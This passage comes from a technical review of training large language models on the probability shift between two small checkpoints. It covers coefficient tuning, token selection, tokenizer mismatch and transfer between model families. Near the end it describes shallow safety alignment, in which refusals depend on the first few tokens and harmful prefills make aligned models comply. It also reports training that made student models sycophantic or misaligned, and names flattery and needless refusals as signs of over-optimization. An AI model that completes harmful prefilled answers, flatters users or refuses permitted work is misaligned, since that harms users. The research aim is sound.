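| 4B pair trained for 500 steps, then transfer | 218 | 244 | 294 |
| 4B pair trained for 1,200 steps, then transfer | 485 | 510 | 561 |

For a single 8B model, the better pair makes training take almost three times as long. It saves time only from the fourth model on, and then only about 15%. The weaker pair saves time from the second model on, but the result may be weaker.

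If someone else has already released a suitable pair, the developer needs compute only for the transfer. In Feng and colleagues' best-known example, Qwen3-1.7B gained ten points on AIME 2024 in 4 hours on 8 GPUs. They compare this with Polaris, a recipe for direct reinforcement learning that used 32 GPUs for at least a week to bring the same model to a similar level.

Generating answers takes most of the time, so the extra scoring by the small pair adds relatively little. W2S-OPD needed 20% more time per step than ordinary copying, and OPD² needed between 8% and 28% more overall. A developer who has to train the pair should therefore choose a model much smaller than the target, or plan to reuse the pair several times.

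## Setting the strength and discarding unreliable signal

A pair of small models determines which direction to shift the strong model, but not how far. The strength coefficient sets how far by dividing the shift, and a bad choice can make a useful pair harmful. The shift can also be wrong or meaningless at particular tokens, which no single coefficient can fix.

### Why one coefficient cannot fit every pair

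The size of a small pair's shift depends on β, the weight of the KL penalty in the small model's training, which can't be determined from the checkpoints. Suppose two developers train the same small model on the same reward, one with a β of 0.1 and the other with 0.05. The second pair's shift is then twice as large, so a strong model needs a coefficient of 2 with the second pair to get the same result as a coefficient of 1 with the first. If the developers left out the penalty, as Feng and colleagues did with their small models, the size of the shift depends on how long and how aggressively they trained.

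The strong model's optimum raises the small pair's ratio to the power 1/α, where α is the strength coefficient, so halving α squares the result. Suppose the strong model starts out giving two answers equal probability, and the first answer's shift is higher by 2. The table shows the optimum if these are the only possible answers.

| Strength coefficient | Odds in favour of the first answer | Its probability |
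|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2.7 to 1 | 0.73 |
| 1 | 7.4 to 1 | 0.88 |
| 0.5 | 55 to 1 | 0.982 |
| 0.25 | 2,981 to 1 | 0.9997 |

The strong model keeps much of its own uncertainty at a setting of 2 but almost none at 0.25. If the pair of small models ranked these two answers wrongly, the strong model will nearly always give the worse one at the lower setting.

### Direct-OPD's sweep and its adaptive rule

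Feng and colleagues trained several combinations of a pair of small models and a strong model, trying a range of fixed coefficients. The best value differed between combinations, and they settled on values between 0.8 and 2 for their fixed-coefficient runs. (WSPO's γ needs the same kind of search.) The average implicit reward did not reliably indicate the best coefficient, since the run with the higher reward was more accurate on test problems in one combination and less accurate in another.

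Their explanation is that with a weak penalty, the strong model can drift into text that has low probability under both small checkpoints, where the ratio of their probabilities is mostly noise. A strong penalty keeps the model from following the shift at all. The penalty coefficient therefore also affects how reliable the reward is, because it influences which text the small checkpoints score.

Their alternative to a sweep adjusts α before every update. Let r̄ be the average shift of the strong model's 16 most likely next tokens, weighted by its own probabilities and taken over the whole batch. The rule is

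new α = α × 1.01 if r̄ is positive, or α × 0.99 if r̄ is negative

and α always stays between 0.5 and 2.5. A positive average means that the strong model already leans towards tokens that training made more likely in the small model, so the rule strengthens the penalty to keep it from exaggerating them. A negative average means that it still favours tokens that training made less likely, so the rule loosens the penalty and lets it move away from them.

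A little algebra makes the rule easier to interpret. The average shift at any position equals

KL(strong model ‖ small model before) − KL(strong model ‖ small model after)

so its sign depends on which of the two small checkpoints the strong model's predictions are closer to. The rule tightens the penalty once the strong model is closer to the trained checkpoint. This fits the training curves, in which the average shift moved towards zero after an initial correction. But nothing guarantees that a strong model answers best when it is equally far from both small checkpoints, especially if it was better than either of them to begin with.

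The rule is also slow. Going from one limit to the other takes about 160 updates, over half of a default run of 300, so the starting value still matters. Since a transfer takes only a few hours, a developer has time to compare the rule with three or four fixed values.

### Why shorter training answers worked better

The reliability of the shift also depends on how far into an answer the small pair has to score. Feng and colleagues trained Qwen3-1.7B for 40 steps on answers cut off at different lengths, with the coefficient fixed at 1. Average accuracy on AIME 2024 and 2025 rose from about 42.6% to 48.8% with 2,000-token answers but only to 45.6% with 6,000-token answers, about half the gain.

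Training on 2,000-token answers works even though the model could write over 31,000 tokens in the test. To see whether training had affected only the openings, the researchers took 64 fixed solutions of about 16,000 tokens and measured how much the strong model's likely next tokens agreed with the small model's shift from its earlier checkpoint to its trained one. Before training, the strong model leaned towards the earlier checkpoint on all 64. After training, it had moved towards the trained checkpoint over the full 16,000 tokens.

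Training on 6,000-token answers made the strong model learn even more of the shift, but this model had the lowest accuracy. The suggested explanation is that the later parts of a long solution look less and less like what the small models would write, so the shift there is large but unreliable.

The best length probably depends on the models. Fu and colleagues got large gains with answers of up to 16,384 tokens, using small and strong models from the same family. The coefficient also stayed at 1 throughout the length experiment, and a stronger penalty might have made the longer answers more useful.

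### Shifts with almost no probability behind them

Cutting answers short removes late text whether or not the shift there is good. *Not Every Token Is Worth Distilling*, which introduced a method called S²D-OPD, looks for unreliable positions individually. The fault it addresses is that a ratio contains no information about the size of the two probabilities. Suppose the strong model is considering the same token at two positions:

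| | First position | Second position |
|---|---|---|
| Small model before training | 0.3 | 0.0001 |
| Small model after training | 0.6 | 0.0002 |
| Log-probability shift | +0.69 | +0.69 |
| Jensen–Shannon divergence | 0.046 | 0.0000085 |

Training noticeably changed the small model's output only at the first position. But Direct-OPD weights each shift by the strong model's probability for the token, so if that probability is 0.3 at both positions, both shifts get the same weight.

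*Not Every Token Is Worth Distilling* proves a general version of this. If the two small checkpoints give the strong model's 16 candidates a total probability of ε, divide it among them differently, and agree on everything else, then ε cancels out of every ratio. Direct-OPD's reward update therefore stays the same however close ε gets to zero.

The last row of the table gives a measure that does depend on size. For the small model's distributions P after training and Q before it, let M be their average, (P + Q)/2. The Jensen–Shannon divergence is

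½ · KL(P ‖ M) + ½ · KL(Q ‖ M)

The divergence is zero if the distributions are identical and can't exceed log 2, about 0.69. (The values in the table are calculated with all other tokens grouped as one.) Training can't have changed the small model's probability for any token or group of tokens by more than the square root of twice the divergence. This limit is 0.30 at the first position, almost exactly the real change, and 0.004 at the second.

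S²D-OPD computes the divergence at every position of an answer, over the 16 candidates plus one entry for all other tokens. It then applies the Direct-OPD update, including the KL penalty, only at the 10% of positions with the highest divergence. This needs no extra passes through the models, because Direct-OPD already computes the probabilities.

The two measures can rank the same position very differently. At one position in a solution written by Qwen3-1.7B, training had lowered the small model's probability for the token "5" from 0.12 to 0.00002. This log-probability shift of −8.7 gave the position the largest reward, in magnitude, of the 8,192 in the answer. But the probability had changed by only 12 percentage points, too little to put the position in the top 10% by that measure.

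The main experiments used two small pairs and four strong models of 1.7 to 8 billion parameters. The strong models were tested on 93 competition problems published after their release. Selection scored higher than training on all positions in seven of the eight settings and tied in the other. It raised average accuracy from 46.4% to 47.3%, a gain of 0.95 points (95% confidence interval 0.40 to 1.54). The strong models averaged 43.6% before the transfer, so selection increased its benefit by about a third. In one setting, Qwen3-8B gained nothing from ordinary Direct-OPD but gained 1.7 points with selection. However, each setting had only one training run, so the interval doesn't cover variation between runs.

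A second experiment gives stronger evidence that the choice of positions matters. The researchers ranked the positions in each answer by divergence, divided them into ten equal groups and trained a separate copy of Qwen3-1.7B on each group. The table gives the best average accuracy on AIME 2024 and 2025 reached during training. The original model scored 43.0%.

| Positions used in training | Best accuracy |
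|---|---|
| All | 51.3% |
| A random 10% | 51.2% |
| The 10% with the highest divergence | 52.9% |

Training on a random tenth of the positions worked as well as training on all of them, so the other ninety percent added almost nothing. Training on any of the three groups with the lowest divergence left the model worse than the original, and with the two lowest it collapsed. In ordinary training the other positions evidently outweigh this damage, but that may not last. After 300 steps on all positions, Qwen3-4B's accuracy had fallen from its initial 69.2% to 67.2%.

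The exact cutoff seems unimportant, as keeping anywhere from 5% to 20% of positions changed the best accuracy by less than a point. However, selection can't separate good changes from bad ones. In one solution, the strong model was about to describe the number 6 as odd. Training had raised the small model's probability of "odd" by about 0.41, and S²D-OPD kept this change because it was large. If reinforcement learning taught the small model a confident mistake, selection by divergence will concentrate training on that mistake.

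### Going past the trained model on purpose

Some researchers deliberately push a model further than its teacher went. Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Learning beyond Teacher*, a different team from SePO's, did this by adding a scaling factor to on-policy distillation. They call the general framework G-OPD, and ExOPD when the factor is above one. The factor multiplies the shift, so it works like one over the strength coefficient, and a larger value means a larger change. In the simplest case the student starts as the same checkpoint as the teacher did, and its target is

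log target = log teacher + (factor − 1) · log( teacher / earlier checkpoint )

up to a constant. If there are two possible tokens and training raised the first from 0.3 to 0.6 in the teacher, a factor of 1 gives a target of 0.6. A factor of 1.25 raises the target to 0.67, and a factor of 2 raises it to 0.84.

Yang and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B by reinforcement learning, once for mathematics and once for code, and distilled the resulting teachers back into the original 4B model. A factor of 1.25 beat both ordinary copying and the teachers, but 1.5 could make training unstable. Yang and colleagues suspect that the student then favors tokens whose ratios are extreme because of some bias. Answers also grew longer as the factor rose.

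Part of the benefit of overshooting may come from completing the teacher's unfinished training. Overshooting beat the mathematics teacher, which had trained for 500 steps, by 2.0 points. Against a teacher trained for 1,200 steps, it led by only 0.3 points in mathematics, though still by 1.2 in code.

Li and colleagues got much worse results with the same method. The table compares the two papers' average accuracy in percent. The last four rows all cover mathematics.

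| Student | Before | Teacher | Copying | Factor of 1.25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B without thinking, mathematics (Yang and colleagues) | 15.4 | 46.0 | 46.5 | 48.0 |
| Qwen3-4B without thinking, code (Yang and colleagues) | 52.4 | 61.2 | 60.8 | 62.1 |
| R1-Distill-1.5B (Li and colleagues) | 39.0 | 55.3 | 52.9 | 49.9 |
| Qwen3-4B (Li and colleagues) | 62.8 | 65.6 | 59.2 | 48.8 |
| Llama-3.2-3B (Li and colleagues) | 7.0 | 13.0 | 1.1 | 7.0 |
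| Phi-4-mini (Li and colleagues) | 15.1 | 18.0 | 12.9 | 12.2 |

They attribute this to noise. Both papers score only the token that the student sampled, and overshooting multiplies the random variation in that score. The added variance grows with the square of the factor minus one, however close the student already is to the teacher. If the teacher learned little, the shift contains little signal relative to this noise. That matches the last three rows, where reinforcement learning had improved the teacher by only 2.8 to 6.0 points.

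Overshooting can't be the whole cause, though, because plain copying also left those three students worse than before. The length of training may also matter. Yang and colleagues stopped after 50 steps and warn that training longer can hurt. Li and colleagues trained for 500 steps, and their R1-Distill student peaked by step 150 with factors of 1.25 and 1.5.

Direct-OPD avoids some of this noise by averaging over 16 candidate tokens. Doing the same for plain copying improved the Llama result from 1.1% to 6.0% and the Phi result from 12.9% to 16.8%. In every experiment in the table, though, the student and teacher began as the same model. Yang and colleagues also distilled larger teachers into smaller students, and a factor of 1.25 again beat copying. Neither paper covers the opposite case, in which the shift comes from a model smaller than the student, so a factor above one is better tested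 after an ordinary transfer has worked.

### Overshooting only where the signal looks reliable

Sun, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *REOPD*, found that the best fixed factor was 1.25 for mathematics and 1.5 for code, even with the same 4B base model. Their method keeps the ordinary copying signal at every token and varies only the overshoot:

factor at a token = 1 + budget × weight

The weight is close to 1 where the student and the teacher give the token nearly the same probability, and drops quickly as the two probabilities diverge. With the paper's settings, it is about 0.45 if the teacher's probability is 11% higher than the student's, and below 0.001 if it is 35% higher. The student therefore has to catch up with the teacher at a token before it can go further. The budget, between 0 and 1, applies to the whole batch. It grows when more of the shift falls on tokens with high weights, and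 shrinks when the shifts are large.

| Method | Mathematics | Code |
|---|---|---|
| Copying | 46.28% | 62.55% |
| Best fixed factor | 47.47% | 63.60% |
| REOPD | 47.66% | 63.45% |

REOPD roughly matches a factor tuned separately for each subject, without needing a sweep. Its lead over the best fixed factor in mathematics is too small to mean much. One of the paper's variants sets the overshoot to zero, which makes it identical to copying, but its score of 46.48% differs from copying's by about as much as that lead.

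Removing the weights lowered the mathematics score to 43.39%, below the score from copying. But the weights added only 0.19 points at a fixed factor of 1.25, so they seem to matter mainly as protection when the budget is high. By the end of training, the average factor had risen to between 1.8 and 1.9.

*D²-OPD* (Fang, Wang and Pei, 2026) directly limits the distance between the target and the teacher. The same factor can move the target much further from the teacher at some positions than at others, because the shifts vary in size. D²-OPD therefore caps the KL divergence of the target from the teacher at each position, and reduces the overshoot until the target meets the cap. A cap of 1 is fairly loose, since the target may still put all its probability on any token to which the teacher gives at least 0.37. Even so, the cap took effect at more than 60% of positions early in training.

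When they distilled Qwen3-8B into Qwen3-4B-Base, average accuracy on three mathematics tests was 47.2% with the cap and 43.3% without it. It was 34.2% when the student wasn't trained to overshoot the teacher, so overshooting helped a great deal here. The cap still needs tuning, since they used a value of 4 instead of 1 in one of their three settings.

The same experiments independently test Direct-OPD's adaptive rule. With the published rule, Direct-OPD beat copying by 4.0 to 6.5 points in all three settings. ExOPD beat copying by 4.5 and 5.8 points in two settings but trailed it by 5.1 in the third. All the teachers were larger than their students, so the results are stronger evidence for the rule's stability than for transfer from a weaker model.

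### Warning signs during a run

The average shift can't measure success, because training raises it directly. As with any learned reward, pushing it too far can make real quality fall while the reward still rises. A developer should therefore test the strong model every 20 to 50 steps on a separate set of problems that a verifier can check, or on prompts whose answers people rate.

| Sign | Likely cause | What to change |
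|---|---|---|
| The average shift stays high while accuracy stalls or falls | The strong model writes text that is improbable under both small checkpoints | Raise the strength coefficient, shorten the training answers or keep only high-divergence positions |
| Accuracy peaks early and then declines | Noise or bias in the shift builds up over many updates | Return to the best checkpoint and stop there, or resume with position selection |
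| Answers get longer with no gain in accuracy | The shift rewards length, or the scaling factor is too high | Bring the factor back to 1, then try another reference checkpoint for the small pair |
| More answers break the required format | Overshooting | Lower the scaling factor |
| Next-token predictions become almost certain and answers repetitive | The penalty is too weak | Raise the strength coefficient |
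| Accuracy and the average shift both barely move | The penalty is too strong, or the small model learned too little | Halve the strength coefficient, then try a later checkpoint of the small model |

Several of these signs can appear together. In the sweep by Li and colleagues, raising ExOPD's factor from 0.5 to 2 reduced the share of correctly formatted answers from 92% to 64%, and answers grew to as many as 8,700 tokens. Accuracy was 52.9% with a factor of 1 but ended at 46.2% with a factor of 2. A falling format score is a useful sign because a program can check it at every step, even for tasks where a person has to judge the answer itself.

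A high average shift is harder to interpret, because it accompanied the best accuracy in some of Feng and colleagues' runs. The small checkpoints' log-probabilities on the strong model's recent answers can help. If both have dropped sharply, the strong model has drifted out of the range where the pair is informative, and the first remedy to try is a larger coefficient. If they have not dropped and accuracy is still falling, the shift is probably rewarding the wrong thing, and the developer should reconsider the choice of pair.

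All these symptoms come from runs on mathematics and code, where a drop in accuracy shows up within minutes. If the shift is meant to make a model more helpful or careful, over-optimization may first appear as flattery or needless refusals. An automatic check would miss these, so people should read some of the model's answers as part of the regular tests.

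## Moving a shift between model families and tokenizers

Published small pairs often come from a different family than the strong model a developer wants to train, or from an older generation of the same family. A log-probability shift may still be usable because, unlike a weight delta, it doesn't require shared ancestry. But the two families may split text into different tokens, start with different preferences and reason in different styles. Each mismatch disrupts the calculation differently, and researchers have made much more progress on some than on others.

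### One word, two sets of tokens

A tokenizer splits text into tokens before a model processes it. Suppose the strong model's tokenizer splits "unhappiness" into "un" and "happiness", while the small pair's tokenizer splits it into "unhappi" and "ness". Direct-OPD and Proxy OPD need a shift for "un", but the small models never generate "un" as a separate step because they generate "unhappi" or "unfair" as single tokens.

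Suppose alignment raised the small model's probability of "unhappi" from 0.1 to 0.2, lowered that of "unfair" from 0.2 to 0.1, and raised that of "ness" after "unhappi" from 0.50 to 0.55. The shifts of "unhappi" and "ness" are then +0.69 and +0.10, which add up to +0.79 for the whole word. If no other token starts with "un", the probability that the next two letters are "un" was 0.3 both before and after alignment. The correct shifts for the strong model's tokens are therefore zero for "un" and +0.79 for "happiness".

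Feeding the strong model's tokens to the small models doesn't help, because the small models predict poorly when text is split in ways that didn't appear in their training. *Sampling from Your Language Model One Byte at a Time* (Hayase, Liu and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with OLMo2-1B. After "Hello", the model gives " world" a probability of about 0.03. After "Hello" and " wor", it gives "ld" only about 0.0005, because its tokenizer never splits " world" that way. Two small checkpoints given text split this way would both give the right continuation a tiny probability, and the ratio between those probabilities would be mostly noise.

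Hayase and colleagues compute the probability of the text itself. Their method lists every valid token sequence that covers the text so far, letting only the last token run past the end, and adds up the probabilities. For "un", it would add the probabilities of "unhappi" and "unfair" and find the correct shift of zero. This takes little extra computing for a single piece of text, an average of 24.24 tokens compared with 23.51 for the ordinary method. But a model that generates one byte (roughly one letter) at a time does the extra work at every byte. The researchers use the method to apply a small pair's correction during generation to a model with a different tokenizer, which is the most direct way to move a shift between tokenizers.

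### Scoring longer pieces of text

Scoring whole answers is much simpler because the small checkpoints can process the finished text with their own tokenizer, as they do in Weak-to-Strong Search. WSPO could work this way too, because its loss compares only totals, but the developer would have to choose which model's token count to use when dividing by length. ConG avoids the tokenizer problem because its strong model learns from text that the small pair generated.

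Whole-answer scores don't show which part of an answer earned the reward. Work on distillation between model families has produced several ways to recover some of that detail. *ACTD* (2026), following Patiño and colleagues (2025), separates two problems: the models split text at different places, and their vocabularies differ.

For the first problem, *SimpleOPD* (2026) keeps only the tokens that start and end at the same place under both tokenizers. The other tokens get no signal from the teacher, because nothing determines how to divide one teacher token's log-probability among several student tokens. *Breaking the Tokenizer Barrier* (2026) instead extends whichever fragment is shorter until both models have covered the same text, and treats the result as one chunk. It keeps the chunks as small as possible so the signal stays close to the words that caused it. *CAST* (2026) regroups aligned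 tokens into larger chunks, of six by default.

*Label-Free Reinforcement Learning via Cross-Model Entropy* (2026) splits each token's log-probability among the other model's tokens, in proportion to how many of its letters fall in each. It adds up the parts instead of averaging them, because an average would make the reward depend on how finely the tokenizer divides the text. *Experience Sharing in Mutual Reinforcement Learning for Heterogeneous Language Models* (2026) does something similar word by word and states that the result is approximate.

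For the second problem, *Cross-Tokenizer On-Policy Distillation via Byte-Prefix Marginalization* (2026) assigns each teacher token to the longest student token that is a prefix of it. If the strong model has no longer token that fits, the probabilities of "unhappi" and "unfair" both go to "un". This gives the right shift for "un", but the method works only where both models start a new token. After "un", the small pair is still in the middle of "unhappi", so "happiness" gets no shift, although all of the shift in this example belongs there. *Beyond Token Alignment* (2026) addresses this gap by tracking the unfinished part of the teacher's token while the student completes it over several tokens.

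| How the method assigns the shift | "un" | "happiness" |
|---|---|---|
| Exact, from probabilities of text | 0 | +0.79 |
| In proportion to letters | +0.20 | +0.59 |
| Only tokens with identical boundaries | no signal | no signal |
| Smallest shared chunk | +0.79 for the two together | |
| Longest matching token, at shared boundaries | 0 | no signal |

Researchers designed these alignment methods for copying a teacher, which involves comparing the teacher with the student. A small pair is a little easier to work with, because the developer can subtract one small checkpoint from the other on their own tokens before carrying the result over. For a first attempt with mismatched tokenizers, whole answers or small chunks seem safer, because the proportional split creates a preference for "un" that did not come from alignment training.

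Even perfect alignment leaves one difference in place, because the tokenizer also affects what a model learns. *How Far Does Lossless Re-tokenization Move an RLVR Update?* (2026) studies this with words made of the letters a and b. Two simple models start with the same probabilities for every word, but one treats each word as a token and the other each letter. In a simplified update, training adds a fixed amount to the raw score of every token in a rewarded word. If all four two-letter words start at 0.25 and an update adds 1 for the word "aa", the results are:

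| | aa | ab | ba | bb |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One token per word | 0.475 | 0.175 | 0.175 | 0.175 |
| One token per letter | 0.534 | 0.197 | 0.134 | 0.134 |

The letter model now prefers "ab" to "ba" only because "ab" shares its first token with the rewarded word. Applying that model's shift to any strong model would transfer this preference, however carefully the developer matched the text between the two tokenizers.

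### Cross-family tests that share a tokenizer

Several results that sound like transfer between families involve models that tokenize text in nearly the same way. Feng and colleagues describe their strong models as coming from two families, R1-Distill and Qwen3, but R1-Distill-7B (in full, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B) is a Qwen model that DeepSeek fine-tuned. Successive Qwen generations split ordinary text in essentially the same way. Direct-OPD relies on this because it looks up the shift for the strong model's candidate tokens without converting them.

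Fu and colleagues explicitly define their method for models with a common vocabulary. All their experiments use Qwen models, and they list tests beyond Qwen as future work. Heo and colleagues report gains for both Qwen3 and Gemma4 students, which shows that the shift is useful in more than one family, but not that it can be carried from one family to the other. Their method also measures the shift at the student's own tokens. The results of Feng, Fu and their colleagues are therefore evidence about different starting points and styles of reasoning, with the tokenizer held nearly constant.

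### From an older generation to a newer one

Fu and colleagues' transfer from Qwen2.5 to Qwen3 is the clearest test of different starting points. They trained Qwen3-8B, without thinking mode, using the shift between Qwen2.5-7B and Skywork-OR1-Math-7B, a mathematics model that another group developed from Qwen2.5-7B. The table gives average accuracy on four competitions.

| Model | Accuracy |
|---|---|
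| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.7% |
| Skywork-OR1-Math-7B | 45.2% |
| Qwen3-8B at the start | 17.3% |
| Qwen3-8B after its own reinforcement learning | 44.5% |
| Qwen3-8B, copying Skywork | 44.1% |
| Qwen3-8B, using the Skywork shift | 52.5% |

The shift beat copying by 8.4 points, about the same lead as in the transfer from the 1.7B Qwen3 pair, so the change of generation did not visibly weaken it. Qwen3-8B also finished well above Skywork. The comparison with Qwen3-8B's own reinforcement learning is less informative, because that run had 400 steps on one dataset, while Skywork's developers used several datasets and training methods. The shift therefore reflects everything that turned a model with almost no success on these problems into a specialist, not just a single reward. Qwen3-8B also started far behind Skywork, so the test gives little evidence about a strong model that is already ahead.

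### Where the ratio means something

The shift is unreliable on text that neither small checkpoint would plausibly write. Transfer also requires the strong model to cover everything the aligned small model might produce, which is called the support condition. *Test-Time Weak-to-Strong Alignment* derives this condition for flow models by rewriting the corrected strong model as the aligned small model plus whatever the strong model does differently, the same rearrangement that helped explain proxy tuning's weak programming results. If the strong model gives an answer zero probability, multiplying by any ratio leaves it at zero, so a shift can't introduce anything entirely new.

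In the experiments, two small image models, one aligned and one not, guide a frozen larger model at every step of generation. All three must represent images in the same compressed form, or latent space, which acts like a shared vocabulary. A pair of 2.5-billion-parameter Stable Diffusion models raised the 8-billion-parameter model's score from 0.68 to 0.90 on GenEval, which tests whether images contain the right objects in the right arrangement. The larger model's score for placing objects correctly rose from 0.28 to 0.91. The aligned small model scored 0.93 on GenEval overall.

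A second experiment used two FLUX models of equal size that their developers had post-trained separately. The shift from one recovered 70% of its gain on a preference score when applied to the other, so some of the effect was lost even though the models were the same size.

The paper tests the limit of transfer by scaling the correction with multipliers from 0.5 to 8. Most scores rose to a peak, usually at a multiplier between 2 and 4, and then fell. When the correction was too strong, the pair trained on human preferences produced over-saturated colours, and the GenEval pair put its objects on plain white backgrounds. The paper attributes the limit to images leaving the region that the models share, but the faults look just as much like ordinary exploitation of a reward's weaknesses. The experiment can't separate the two causes because it doesn't measure overlap. It also covers only models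 that share a latent space.

### When base models have different values

Model families also differ in what they favour before anyone aligns them. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* asked Llama and Gemma models to name the greatest thing ever in one word. Compared with Gemma 2, Llama 3 leaned towards "Freedom" over "Love" in all 21 pairings of instruction-tuned models, and the gap generally grew with model size. Across many such questions, Llama preferred words about individual achievement and Gemma words about relationships. The pretrained versions showed the same split. (To compare raw log-probabilities, the researchers had to restrict themselves to 82 nouns that are single tokens in both vocabularies.)

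The shift leaves out these initial preferences, but it can still be wrong for another model if it depends on where the small model started. Suppose alignment should bring every model to a probability of 0.5 for "Freedom" and 0.5 for "Love". A small model that starts at 0.2 for "Freedom" has to multiply its odds by 4. A strong model that starts at 0.7 should lower its odds, but applying the small model's shift multiplies them by 4 and raises the probability to about 0.90.

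The same paper reports something like this for explicit reward models trained from a Llama and a Gemma model on identical preference data. During training, the Gemma-based model raised its scores for achievement words such as "choice" and lowered those for words such as "neighbors". The Llama-based model did the opposite, raising its score for "families" and lowering its score for "accuracy". The two models' scores converged only partly. These were reward models, not pairs of language models, but if the log-probabilities of aligned models behave similarly, the shift from a Gemma pair would train a Llama model in the opposite direction from the one it needs.

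Shifts from reinforcement learning or DPO should survive a change of model family better than shifts from supervised fine-tuning. Supervised fine-tuning pulls a model towards a fixed set of answers, so the change the model needs depends on where it starts. With a fixed reward and a KL penalty, the optimum multiplies the odds between two given answers by the same factor, whatever model training starts from. The Skywork shift seems to be an exception, but Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-8B both started far below the level of a trained reasoner, so both needed to move in the same direction.

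### Different styles of reasoning

Two models with the same tokenizer may still solve a problem in different ways. A small model might learn to write "Wait" before it checks a step, where the strong model would write "Let me verify". If "Wait" isn't among the strong model's 16 most likely tokens, Direct-OPD doesn't use its shift, and the small model's training may not have usefully changed the probability of any token that Direct-OPD does use.

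Feng and colleagues measured how far apart the styles are by counting how many of the strong model's most likely next tokens were also among the small model's, given the same text. Earlier work had found that this overlap rises when ordinary distillation succeeds. In Direct-OPD, it rose to a high level for R1-Distill-7B, which reasons much like the R1-Distill-1.5B pair. It stayed lower for the Qwen3 models, which did not become more like the untrained small model instead. They still improved, so a strong model can apparently benefit from the shift without adopting the small model's way of writing.

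Ordinary distillation depends much more on the teacher and student sharing a base model. In *Every Coin Has Two Sides*, Li, Kong and colleagues (2026) compared two teachers for R1-Distill-7B: Polaris-7B, which shared its base model, and Light-R1-14B, which did not. Light-R1-14B was better at math but produced a much weaker student, which gained almost nothing on long chains of problems. Token overlap between teacher and student rose during training only when they shared a base model. A teacher with the same base model also improved the student's programming when all the training problems were mathematical, while a teacher with a different base model mostly improved the student on the kind of problem it trained on.

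Nobody has run the same comparison with shifts. Feng and colleagues' results suggest that subtracting the earlier checkpoint removes much of the dependence on lineage, but they trained and tested on mathematics, the case in which unrelated teachers also do best. A developer who uses a pair of checkpoints from another lineage should test the strong model on other subjects before assuming that the training generalizes.

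Copying may work poorly because much of the difference between two models is style. In *Reinforcing What the Student Has Learned*, Fang, Zhong and colleagues (2026) found that the gap between teacher and student log-probabilities was on average 3.5 times as large on style words as on mathematical content. Much of the training signal in copying therefore concerns the teacher's style. They instead scale the update by the student's own shift from its pretrained base model, so its size no longer depends on how differently the teacher writes, and use the teacher only to check the direction. In five combinations of Qwen3 students and teachers, this raised average mathematics accuracy by 7.8 to 10.4 points over ordinary distillation.

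### Log-linearity as an explanation

The transfers that work raise the question of why a change in one model's probabilities should mean anything to another. *Subliminal Effects in Your Data*, a 2026 paper on how datasets pass on traits that no single example shows, proposes a mechanism based on log-linearity. Lecture notes from MIT present the same theory. Its starting point is the low-logit-rank hypothesis: in a large table of a model's log-probabilities, with a row for each context and a column for each continuation, a fairly small set of numbers per row and column reproduces most of the entries. A simplified version for one prompt x and answer y is

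log p(y | x) ≈ w · φ(x, y)

where φ is a list of features of the text and w is the weight that the model gives to each. If fine-tuning changes w and leaves φ alone, the shift is

( w after − w before ) · φ(x, y)

Suppose the only features are how much an answer checks its own work and how brief it is, and training moves their weights from (0.2, 0.5) to (0.9, 0.5). The shift is then 0.7 times the amount of checking. A strong model with the same two features can add 0.7 to its own first weight whatever its starting weights w, so the two models' starting preferences don't need to match.

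This all assumes that the features are at least approximately the same in both models. A strong model may distinguish a sound proof from one that is only plausible. If the small model does not distinguish them, the small pair's shift can't reward the difference. The theory also doesn't guarantee that a change of 0.7 is the right amount for the strong model, so the problem of opposite corrections for Llama and Gemma remains.

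The best evidence for shared features comes from logit-linear selection. For each pair in an ordinary preference dataset, this method measures how much a system prompt, such as one asking for flattery, raises a teacher model's log-probability of the preferred answer relative to the rejected one. This score is the difference between two shifts, each caused by a prompt instead of alignment training. The method keeps the high-scoring pairs, and other models then train on them with DPO, without the system prompt. In *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026), every student model tested became more sycophantic or more misaligned, depending on the prompt, when trained on these pairs than when trained on randomly selected ones.

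The students were different models from the teacher, but they didn't need to share its vocabulary because the signal reached them as ordinary text. A developer could try the same thing with a small aligned pair, using its shift to select preference data for a strong model of any family. However, the experiments involved broad traits that many models can already display, so they don't show that two families share the finer features needed to tell a correct step in a proof from a wrong one.

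## Testing whether the strong model inherits shallow safety training

Safety training is shallow if it changes a model's predictions mainly in the first few tokens of an answer. Such a model refuses a harmful request by starting with words like "I cannot", and the rest of the refusal follows from that opening. A small pair's shift reflects where alignment changed the small model, so a strong model trained on the shift may end up with equally shallow safety. Ordinary safety tests would not reveal the problem, because the model would still refuse.

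### How researchers measured the depth

*Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* compared the base and aligned versions of Llama-2-7B and Gemma-7B on 330 harmful requests, each paired with a harmful answer from another model. At every position, the researchers gave both versions the same preceding text and computed the KL divergence between their next-token distributions. The divergence was much higher at the first few tokens than later. Once the text contained the start of a harmful answer, the aligned model predicted nearly the same continuation as the base model.

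Whether a model answered safely depended mostly on the opening words of its answer. Llama-2-7B-Chat began 96.1% of its answers with "I cannot" or "I apologize". When the researchers made the base model begin with "I apologize, but I cannot", its share of harmful answers fell from 68.6% to 2.1%. The base model had learned in pretraining how refusals continue. Conversely, when an answer had already begun to comply, the aligned models often completed it harmfully, and they did so in more than half of the cases after a long enough start.

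The paper attributes this shallowness to the training data. People who write example answers don't write ones that begin with harmful instructions and then turn into refusals. In RLHF, a model that always opens with a refusal almost never produces a harmful opening that the reward model could penalize.

Lyu, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment*, give another reason why safety training is shallow, based on gradients. Once an answer has begun as a refusal, the base model predicts the following words confidently. They prove that if the model gives each later token a probability above 1 − ε, the gradient of its predictions at those positions is smaller than a constant times √(2ε), so fine-tuning and DPO barely change those predictions. In two Llama base models, the probability of the next token rose sharply after the first few positions, but only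 to around 0.5, so the proof describes an idealized case. *Rethinking Deep Alignment Through The Lens Of Incomplete Learning* (2025) also attributes shallow safety to weak gradients at later positions.

That confidence also limits the shift. Since no probability can exceed 1, a token that starts at 0.5 can shift by at most +0.69, and one that starts at 0.95 by at most +0.05. Near-zero shifts are therefore normal and harmless late in a refusal, but they are a concern in an answer that has started badly.

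### Training for deeper safety

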